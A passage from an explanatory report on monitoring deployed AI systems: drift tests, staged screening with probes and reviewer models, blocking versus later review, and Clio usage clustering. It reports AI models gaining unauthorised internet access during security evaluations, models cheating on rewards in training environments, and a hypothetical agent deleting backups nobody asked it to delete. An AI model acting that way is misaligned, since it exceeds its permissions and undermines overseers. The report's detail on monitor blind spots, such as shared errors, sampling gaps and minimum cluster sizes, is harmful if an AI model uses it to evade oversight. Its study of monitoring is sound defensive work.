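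A more direct remedy is to check a random sample of recent answers. This assumes that the sample represents all the traffic and that the checkers are right. If they overlook 20% of wrong answers and reject 3% of right ones, a rise in the true error rate from 2% to 4% will look like a rise from 4.5% to 6.1%. At the same rate of false alarms, the CUSUM would then need about 12 days to detect the rise instead of five. The checkers' standards must also stay the same. If the provider updates a language model that does the checking, an apparent decline in the system's performance may come from the update.

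Random samples are a poor way to monitor rare failures. In the earlier example, the assistant gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 100,000. A CUSUM with a threshold of 5 would need about a million checked cases to detect a doubling of that rate, or 28 years at 100 cases a day.

Rerunning a fixed set of test questions avoids the wait, because the provider already knows the answers. It also helps identify the cause. Because the questions don't change, a rise in wrong answers probably comes from a change in the system. But the method is reliable only if the questions still resemble what users ask, the answer key is still correct, and the test requests take the same route through the servers as users' requests. If the tax law changes, for example, an assistant that keeps giving the old answer will keep passing until someone updates the key.

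Scores on fixed tests also vary between runs, because a model's answers are partly random. If an assistant has a 90% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, its score will typically vary by about 1.3 percentage points, so a single run would not reveal a one-point decline. Repeated runs could reveal it, particularly if a CUSUM adds up their results.

The most ambitious remedy is to estimate accuracy without any new correct answers. Suppose a diagnostic model has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and 10% of patients have the disease. The model flags 13.5% of patients, and its precision, the share of flagged patients who are ill, is 67%. One month, it flags 22%. If ill and healthy patients each look the same as before, the disease must have become more common. Solving for the new share of patients with the disease gives 20%, which implies that precision has risen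 to 82%.

But suppose the disease is no more common than before, and a new laboratory machine gives higher readings, raising the model's false alarm rate to 14%. The model would again flag 22% of patients, but precision would have fallen to 41%. Because the flag rate is the same in both cases, it cannot be used on its own to tell an outbreak from a faulty machine. The method gives the right answer only under label shift, and checking that assumption requires some newly confirmed diagnoses. A simpler method, averaging the model's own confidence in its answers, has the same weakness because it assumes that the confidence is still accurate after the change.

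Dolin and colleagues describe methods for situations where people can label only a few new cases. The methods pick the most informative cases while keeping the test valid. Labelling the cases where the model's confidence is lowest would make the test invalid, because those cases are harder than average and would overstate the error rate.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a program in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) compared the program's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis developed in 2,552 (7%) of those stays. The program calculated a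 new score every 15 minutes.

At the alert level the researchers examined, the program flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the program scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives Epic's own reported range as 76% to 83%. The review pooled three outside evaluations and got 65%.

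Part of the gap came from a disagreement about ground truth, which no statistical test can settle. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not what matters to patients.

A test for change might have found nothing at Michigan, because the program may have performed this badly there from its first day. A CUSUM that took its normal error rate from the hospital's early results would then have treated poor performance as normal. This is a good reason to add a second test, which Dolin and colleagues also propose, to compare current performance with a fixed minimum. The second test also helps after updates, because a provider that measures a new normal error rate after each update and compares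 results only with that rate could accept a long series of small declines.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals could adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version scored between 82% and 92% on the measure on which the first had scored 63% at Michigan, and it beat the first version at every site. But when the researchers set the alert level at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis. The required alert level ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or give its staff far too many alerts. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

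Wong and colleagues also point out that a program in use can change the ground truth. Their definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case and the alert more likely to count as correct. Sepsis rates did not rise noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. But any monitoring that takes its ground truth from people who have seen the system's output has this problem.

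### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse over the preceding weeks, even though nobody had changed the models.

The first fault began on August 5, when some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs, which made the answers worse. It initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Later messages from the same person tended to go to the same servers, so some users were affected much more than others. Anthropic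 deployed a fix on September 4, 30 days after the fault began.

The second fault, which started on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into computer code. On September 2, Anthropic reversed the change that caused it. The third began on August 25 and 26, when new code for choosing each next word exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. The bug sometimes removed the most likely word from consideration. It appeared or disappeared depending on details such as which operations had run before. Anthropic removed the new code from the affected models between September 4 and 12.

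Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The company's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy tests. Its privacy rules kept engineers from looking at many of the conversations that had gone wrong. Three faults with different symptoms also overlapped, so the reports pointed to no single cause.

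An overall error rate can easily hide a fault like the first one, as a rough calculation with invented rates shows. Suppose that Claude normally got 2% of answers wrong and that misrouted requests went wrong 20% of the time. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall error rate would rise only to 2.1%, which the CUSUM described above would treat as normal. With 16% misrouted, it would reach 4.9%, and 100 checks a day would detect the change in about three days. But if the provider kept a separate CUSUM for short requests on each type of server, about 40 checked answers from the faulty group would be enough to detect the fault, even in the first week. This requires records of which server handled each request. It also requires deliberate sampling from small groups, since a random sample of 100 requests would include, on average, fewer than one misrouted request.

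In response, Anthropic developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and it promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users. It also added a check for unexpected characters before new code goes live. Testing the live systems addresses the problem that fixed questions can take a different route from users' requests, but the tests would still have to reach the affected servers often enough to detect a fault. The company concluded that it also needs continuous feedback from users, whose descriptions of specific changes had helped it isolate the faults.

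## Screening conversations and actions for known kinds of harm

Random samples seldom catch very rare harms. A provider that knows what it is looking for, such as attempts to get help with fraud or agents deleting files that nobody asked them to delete, can screen every conversation instead. But examining 10 million conversations a day carefully would be very expensive, and most flags for a rare harm would be false alarms. Large providers deal with both problems by screening in stages.

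### How the stages work

A detector that needs little compute examines every conversation and action. A stronger model reviews what the detector flags, an AI agent gathers context on the cases that still look suspicious, and a person decides what to do.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes two common kinds of detector. One is a language model prompted with a question, such as "Does this conversation contain an attempt at fraud?", and its answer serves as the signal. The other is a probe, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

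A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a total z, and converts z into a probability using p = 1/(1 + e^−z). A total of −7 gives about 0.1%, and a total of 3 gives 95%. Developers set the weights by training the probe on examples labelled harmful or harmless. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations to answer. A probe adds perhaps a few thousand multiplications to the billions that a large model performs for each token (a word or part of a word).

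A language model given an instruction takes far more computing power to run, but it can weigh context and doesn't need labelled examples. When enough computing power is available, the paper recommends a combination called prompted probing. The model receives a description of what to look for, and a probe then reads the resulting activations. Prompted probing needed less training data than the alternatives and worked well on new kinds of examples.

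Suppose an employee asks a coding agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes a folder of backups. The probe's score jumps at the delete command. A stronger model reads the session and finds that the employee asked the agent to remove "old files", which may or may not include backups. An investigating agent looks up the folder and finds that another team owns it and used it last week. A person calls that team, restores the folder and removes the agent's permission to delete shared files.

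In October 2026, OpenAI described a layered screening system for its internal traffic. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, layer 2 is an investigative agent, and layer 3 is an automated investigation, followed by a human response. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the probes run on every token the model produces. Later stages examine the agent's tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

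OpenAI's earlier system, described in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), reviewed coding agents' sessions only after they ended. Before the security incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI did not monitor all the training runs and other internal work in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools in training or evaluations, and whenever a newer model, Astra, uses tools for any purpose.

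OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, although the figure varies a lot. Monitoring in stages uses less computing power because few cases reach the most demanding stages. Suppose a reviewing model needs 1,000 times as much computing power per conversation as a probe, and the probe flags one conversation in 1,000. Reviewing the flagged conversations then takes about as much computing power as running the probe on everything, so the two stages together use about twice as much as the probe alone. Running the reviewing model on every conversation would use about 1,000 times as much as the probe alone.

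### Why most flags are false

Suppose one in 100,000 of the example assistant's conversations is harmful in the way a detector looks for, so that each day 100 conversations are harmful and 9,999,900 are harmless. The detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

- It flags 95% of the 100 harmful conversations, which is 95.
- It flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, which is about 10,000.
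- Its precision is 95/(95 + 10,000), or 0.94%, so about one flag in 106 is real.

If a person needed ten minutes to check each flag, the provider would need about 210 people working eight-hour days, and they would spend 99% of their time on harmless conversations. A more sensitive detector would barely help, because even if it caught all 100 harmful conversations, its precision would rise only to 1%. The provider needs fewer false alarms, and a second stage can reduce them.

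Suppose the second stage has a sensitivity of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the first stage's, so it is no more likely to misclassify a conversation that the first stage misclassified. It passes on about 90 of the 95 harmful conversations and 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones. Precision rises to 47%, and four people can check all the flags. But the second stage misses about five harmful conversations that the first stage caught, so the two stages together miss about 10 of the 100.

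But the two stages' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If a crime novelist asks how a character might launder money, both stages may flag the conversation because of its vocabulary. The table shows how much this matters.

| Screening | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 95 | 10,000 | 0.94% |
| Two stages with independent errors | 90 | 100 | 47% |
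| Two stages, where the second repeats a fifth of the first's false alarms | 90 | 2,000 | 4.3% |
| Two stages that make exactly the same mistakes on these cases | 95 | 10,000 | 0.94% |

In the last case, the second stage uses extra computation without changing any decisions. To detect this problem, the provider has to test the second stage on conversations that the first has already flagged. Testing it on ordinary harmless conversations would not reveal the problem, because the first stage's false alarms make up only 0.1% of harmless traffic. The second stage could repeat every one of them and still have an overall false alarm rate of 1%.

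*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. This makes shared errors a realistic worry, because models with similar training may misread the same conversation in the same way. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, including whether the monitors cover all internal use, would detect a rogue agent, and deserve trust. A first pilot with OpenAI is under way or planned.

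Stages are less likely to share mistakes when they use different evidence. In the backup example, the investigating agent looked up who owned the folder, which rereading the conversation would not have revealed. A model's written reasoning can also help, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) indicates that such reasoning is becoming less reliable evidence.

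### Estimating what the first stage misses

Reviewers see the first stage's false alarms every day but normally don't see the harmful conversations it misses. In March 2026, according to Tarre, OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how often its monitor missed problems in open-ended real traffic.

A provider can estimate how many harmful conversations its screening misses by also having reviewers check a random sample of unflagged conversations. If the sample is 5%, each harmful conversation they find represents about 20 among all unflagged conversations.

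In the example, the first-stage detector misses five harmful conversations a day, or 150 in a 30-day month, and a 5% sample would contain about 7.5 of them. Suppose reviewers find eight. The provider multiplies by 20 and estimates that the detector missed 160. In the same month, the detector correctly flagged 2,850, so its estimated sensitivity is 2,850/(2,850 + 160), or 94.7%, close to the true 95%. But because eight is a small number, the detector could plausibly have missed anywhere from about 70 to 315, which puts its sensitivity between 90% and 98%. A single day's sample would be almost useless, because on 78% of days it would contain no harmful conversations.

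The calculation also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, which is hard to achieve when the harm is so rare. A 5% sample is about 500,000 conversations a day. A second stage with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 5,000 of these a day, while the sample would contain a real case only about once every four days. Later stages would have to remove nearly all the false alarms. If one false alarm a day got through, the month's count would rise from eight to 38, and the detector's estimated sensitivity would fall to 79%.

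The estimate is distorted in the other direction when both stages miss the same harmful conversations. The second stage then finds nothing in the sample, and the provider may conclude that the first stage catches everything. Having people occasionally read unflagged conversations helps catch common problems, but someone who read 1,000 a day would come across one of these rare cases about once every five and a half years.

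Sampling suspicious conversations more heavily makes better use of reviewers' time. Suppose four of the five daily misses are among the 100,000 unflagged conversations that the first stage scored as most suspicious. Reviewing all of those, plus a random 1% of the rest, takes about 199,000 reviews instead of 500,000 and finds four missed cases a day instead of one every four days. Each case from the 1% sample then counts 100 times in the estimate. The provider should keep the random sample because it is the only way to find harmful conversations that the detector scored as harmless.

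Testing a detector on planted cases is faster still and can be done in an afternoon. OpenAI's October account lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, along with audits of current internal traffic. If a detector flags 190 of 200 planted cases, its sensitivity to cases like those is about 95%, give or take three percentage points. Planted cases cover only the harms that someone thought to include, however, so a provider still needs the random sample.

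That sample has to come from the full record of traffic, because the detector's own records may be incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. A sample from the classifiers' logs could not have revealed this, but an auditor who sampled the raw transcripts and looked up the classifiers' result for each conversation would soon have noticed that some had no result.

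### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

A detector can check an action before it takes effect and block it, or examine it afterwards and alert someone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate protections. Anthropic uses both. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had generally monitored its evaluations by running automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, though it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time. It has since built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

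Blocking can prevent harm altogether, but the agent has to wait for each check. If a check takes half a second and an agent takes 200 actions, the task takes 100 seconds longer, even when the user has done nothing wrong. Reviewing afterwards doesn't slow the user down, but harm can continue until someone intervenes. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 actions in that hour.

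A blocking check has to be fast and run on every action it might need to stop, which leaves little time for investigation. A later review can use a slower model or examine only a sample, and can take account of what happened next. In the online shop, a refund that looked normal when the agent issued it would look different after the customer reported that the money had never arrived.

False alarms affect legitimate users much more when the system blocks conversations. If the example assistant's provider blocked every conversation that the first stage flagged, it would interrupt 10,000 harmless conversations a day to stop 95 harmful ones. Let P be the detector's precision, H the harm prevented by blocking a real case, and C the harm done by wrongly interrupting someone. Blocking does more good than harm when P × H is greater than (1 − P) × C. This requires H to be more than 105 times C with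 the first stage alone, but only about 1.1 times C with two independent stages. Preventing help with a biological weapon would easily justify blocking at the first stage, but preventing help with a rude message would not.

Interrupting an agent can do more harm than interrupting a conversation, because the agent may be halfway through a job. If a monitor stops the agent while it is moving a customer database, some records may end up in the old system and some in the new one. A review afterwards can also harm innocent users, since a stranger may read their private conversation, but it doesn't disrupt their work.

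OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system for outside developers that checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The checks run alongside the agent without delaying it, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. The monitor can stop the conversation, but this does not undo the action, and developers generally cannot resume the conversation. OpenAI tells developers that a flag is not proof of wrongdoing and that they should still require human approval for consequential actions.

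The protection also depends on how a developer's software connects to the model. The monitor can stop the agent only if it can link the requests that belong to one conversation. Otherwise, it can only send an alert, and only to developers who have set up a way to receive one. Requests through another interface, Chat Completions, don't get this monitoring, although other safety checks still apply. An alert may not include a reason, particularly if the customer has an agreement that OpenAI will not retain its data. Without a reason, the developer has to work out what happened from its own logs.

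Anthropic tested both blocking and after-the-fact review against incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security evaluations. Its new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers that protect Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and those in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. New monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have caught all but one incident. This is weak evidence for blocking over later review, because there were few incidents and Anthropic built the new monitors after it knew about them.

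Providers can make only the actions that are hard to reverse wait for a check. For example, a shop could hold large refunds until a check finishes but let its AI agent look up orders without waiting, since a mistaken lookup does little damage by itself.

### Searching 481 million old transcripts

Staged screening can also find harm in old records. Anthropic first searched for these incidents in roughly 141,000 transcripts of security evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the first search had not covered, from evaluations in which Claude also turned out to have internet access.

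Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many other evaluations, training environments and logs from agents working under other agents. Judging by Anthropic's list, the search mostly covered testing and training. It does not measure how often Claude causes harm for customers.

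The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed all of these. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. At one minute per transcript, a person working full time would have needed about 77 years to review the flagged transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale.

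Even after the first stage, real cases were rare. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 1.3 million transcripts that Claude reviewed. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless transcripts, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to check.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four incidents make a small test. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. The result is good evidence that these transcripts didn't contain dozens of similar incidents, but weaker evidence that they didn't contain one more.

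### When people dismiss correct flags

The human reviewer at the last stage can also be wrong. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flaws in some training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. These flaws included ways to earn a reward by cheating. Anthropic found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

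Reviewers can easily fall into this habit when almost every flag is false. With the first stage alone in the example above, a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99% of the time. Real problems were common at Anthropic, so false flags probably don't explain what happened there. When the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems that included cheating, broken tasks and configuration errors, and it reinstated them only after fixing them. Workload is a more likely cause, because Anthropic was producing new environments faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to rule on every flag.

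Wrong dismissals also make the detectors look less precise than they are. Suppose reviewers receive the 190 flags from the two independent stages and wrongly dismiss 18 of the 90 real ones. The provider then acts on only 72 of the day's 100 harmful conversations. Its records show 72 confirmed cases among 190 flags, so the detectors' precision appears to be 38% instead of 47%. If the provider responds by making the detectors less sensitive, it will miss even more harmful conversations.

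Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A provider could also send a random sample of dismissed flags to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's decision, or add known harmful cases to the queue and count how many reviewers dismiss. In the example, 18 of the 118 dismissed flags were wrongly dismissed, so rechecking 20 dismissed flags would find about three of the errors. A 5% random sample of unflagged traffic would take about 12 days to find three missed cases.

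## Finding out what a system is being used for

A detector for a listed harm does not reveal a use that nobody listed. Suppose landlords start using the example assistant to write letters that push tenants into leaving by exaggerating the landlord's legal rights. The detectors for scams and stolen cards, weapons, and malware all give these letters low scores, and the provider's records show nothing unusual. The provider could easily add a detector for such letters, but someone would have to think of them first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

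Reading a random sample wouldn't help much either. If landlords write 2,000 of these letters a day, someone who reads 1,000 random conversations a day will find one about every five days. Each looks like a firm but ordinary letter, and the reader has little reason to connect it with last week's. A program that groups conversations by subject could put hundreds of the letters together, where an analyst could notice them without having known to look for them. Anthropic calls this bottom-up discovery.

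### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built a tool for this called Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A small language model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for and in which language. Ordinary code handles simple counts, such as the number of messages.
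2. Another model turns each summary of a user's request into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into k clusters. It starts with k centre points, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments settle. There can be thousands of clusters.
4. A larger model reads 50 random summaries from each cluster, along with 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a name and a two-sentence description that set the cluster apart.
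5. The models that write the summaries and descriptions have instructions to leave out private details. A further model then checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals some.
6. Clio drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
7. A model arranges the remaining clusters in a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories for groups of about 40 similar clusters, merges duplicates and assigns each cluster to the best match, repeating this until there are few enough categories at the top to browse.

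For example, one user in the public dataset WildChat asked for a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio summarised the request in a sentence, put it in a cluster about social media captions, and placed that cluster under digital marketing. With private data, an analyst would see the cluster and its size but not the conversation. Analysts can also colour a map of the clusters by language or growth rate, so a new use spreading quickly should stand out.

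Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, most of it for the first step. At that price, processing all 10 million of the example assistant's daily conversations would cost about $4,900. They do not publish the number of clusters, because people could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

### Testing its accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. It matched 84% of a second set of 19,488 conversations, which covered 18 harmful or unethical topics. The researchers think Claude's evasiveness about such topics explains some of the drop, partly because it made the test conversations worse.

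These figures are weak evidence of how well Clio finds unlisted uses. In this test, Clio received the list of topics and only had to match its clusters to them, and each topic made up about a twentieth of the data. The letters to tenants would make up one conversation in 5,000, and nobody would have listed them as a topic. When the researchers let Clio invent its own categories, most were sensible, but many questions about geopolitics ended up in a category about explaining complex topics and fixing technology problems. An analyst looking for unexpected uses could easily skip that category.

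People also checked the separate steps on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and most errors were topics left out of summaries of long conversations. In 183 clusters, an average of 3% of conversations did not clearly belong to their cluster.

To test privacy, the researchers had a model rate text from 1, for text that identifies a person or small group, to 5, for text that identifies nobody. In an analysis of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The rating model was 98% accurate on a separate set of 1,237 examples.

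That test measured accidental leaks. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) deliberately attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial patient conversations they targeted.

Anthropic commissioned its own test before publishing some Clio results in August 2026. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from the data and could not, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). The test covered only an outsider working from published material. The researchers did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the description echoed the project's wording. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will also hide more of the rare uses.

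### Uses that Anthropic had not planned for

For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that in one run, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so a detector that checked them one at a time should have flagged none of them. Staff investigated the accounts, found that they were automated and coordinated, and removed them.

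Another cluster contained many accounts using the same complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Clio also showed heavy traffic from several accounts whose owners turned out to be reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed all of these accounts too, after staff investigated them. It does not act automatically on a cluster alone, because some users in a suspicious cluster may have done nothing wrong.

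Anthropic has also used Clio when it expected unforeseen uses of its models. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and it ran Clio on conversations in which Claude did so. Staff used the results to refine safety measures and take action against some accounts. Before that year's US elections, a model picked out conversations related to US politics, and Clio grouped them. Anthropic had worried about disinformation campaigns, but most of the election-related activity it removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

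Clusters can also reveal mistakes in the detectors for known harms. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often Anthropic's detectors flagged its conversations. The detectors wrongly flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed sexually explicit text when a user asked to have it translated, an error that reviewers of flagged conversations would not have seen.

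In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks (those that affect others or are hard to undo) in more than half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. Some clusters of conversations described misuse, and Anthropic normally passes these to its Safeguards team. It showed the researchers most of these clusters but withheld those that explained how users had got around its safeguards.

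### What broader usage studies have found

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's largest published study of the chatbot's use, sorted messages into fixed categories instead of clustering them by similarity. It sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. A program removed personal details, and language models then classified each message by topic and purpose, so no researcher read any of them.

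Writing, practical guidance and seeking information made up nearly 80% of use. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% between June 2024 and June 2025, although the number of work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, but at the June 2025 volume that would be about 50 million a day.

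Fixed categories make comparisons like these possible because "writing" means the same thing in both years, whereas two runs of Clio on the same data produce different clusters. But fixed categories can also hide a new use. The classifiers would probably count the letters to tenants as writing, and the provider would see only a slight increase in that category.

How often a provider samples conversations also affects what it can find. For the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) studied conversations from 5 to 12 February, a period too short to show seasonal changes. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) switched to daily sampling and found that questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

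People also seem to be finding more uses for Claude. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic on Claude.ai in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, according to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic Economic Index shows Claude usage diversifying across lower wage tasks*. Both figures come from short samples, so some of the change may be seasonal. If the trend is real, a list of expected uses will cover less of the traffic each year.

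Agents make it harder to infer what a system is doing from what users type. In the June data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Anthropic concluded that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, and added a classifier that labels what each session produces. In chat and Cowork, one of its agent products, the most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%), and guidance (11%).

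Outsiders can learn something about agents without seeing any conversations by counting the tools that developers publish for agents. Most of these tools use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting an agent to files, websites and other software. For the UK AI Security Institute study *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from public repositories and had a language model classify each one by whether it lets an agent read data, helps it reason, or lets it act, for example by editing a file or sending money. Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's classification 81% of the time.

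Stein used download counts as a rough measure of use, though they were available for only about a fifth of the tool packages. Tools for taking action rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Packages made mainly for software development and other IT work accounted for 90% of downloads.

The number of packages that could make payments rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period, so the increase may reflect the growth of agent tools in general more than a shift towards payments. The institute has been working with the Bank of England on this kind of monitoring, which could help financial regulators decide where to ask for interviews and usage data.

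Published tools can give early warning of new uses. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built one into their products. But a download shows only that someone installed a package, perhaps to try it, and the data leaves out private tools. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, reveal little about the task, because an agent can use the same browser tool to buy a train ticket or post fake reviews. These tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Stein expects the method to stop working if agents start building their own tools as they need them.

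### What a minimum cluster size hides

A minimum cluster size stops one person's unusual conversation from appearing as its own cluster, but it also hides uses that only a few people have discovered. Suppose the example assistant's provider studies a week of traffic, which is 70 million conversations, and drops any cluster with fewer than 50. The table shows how many conversations from each of three invented uses would be in the data, on average.

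| Use | Conversations a week | In a 1% sample | In a 10% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters that pressure tenants | 14,000 | 140 | 1,400 |
| A use that occurs once in 100,000 conversations | 700 | 7 | 70 |
| A use that a few dozen people have discovered | 30 | 0.3 | 3 |

Even if Clio grouped every conversation perfectly, the 1% sample would reveal only the letters. The provider would have to sample about 9% of traffic to have a 95% chance of including at least 50 of the 700 conversations in the second row. At the 2024 price, that would cost about $3,000, so money is not the main obstacle. The third use would stay hidden even if the provider processed the whole week, because its 30 conversations fall short of the minimum. Finding it would take at least two weeks of traffic, which the provider may not have if it deletes its logs quickly. If the provider raised the minimum to 500, the 1% sample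 would no longer reveal the letters either.

Clio can miss even a heavy user because it drops clusters that have fewer than the minimum number of accounts. If one person held all 700 conversations in the second row, Clio would drop the cluster at any sampling rate.

Removing the minimums, as Anthropic does for safety work, only partly solves the problem. The k-means algorithm assigns every conversation to a cluster, so it may put the seven from the 1% sample in a much larger cluster nearby. If that cluster has 1,000 conversations and the model that names it is given 50 at random, there is about a 70% chance that it gets none of the seven. Even if it gets one, its description still has to fit the rest of the cluster. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to release, which can put unrelated activities under one label.

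A provider can improve its chances of finding a rare use by narrowing the data first, as Anthropic did before the elections. If a model picked out every conversation about housing, a rare use involving tenants would make up a larger share of what remained and would be more likely to form its own cluster. But someone would first have to suspect that housing was worth examining. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. A detector for a listed harm suits that task better because it examines each conversation separately.

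### Intent and missing users

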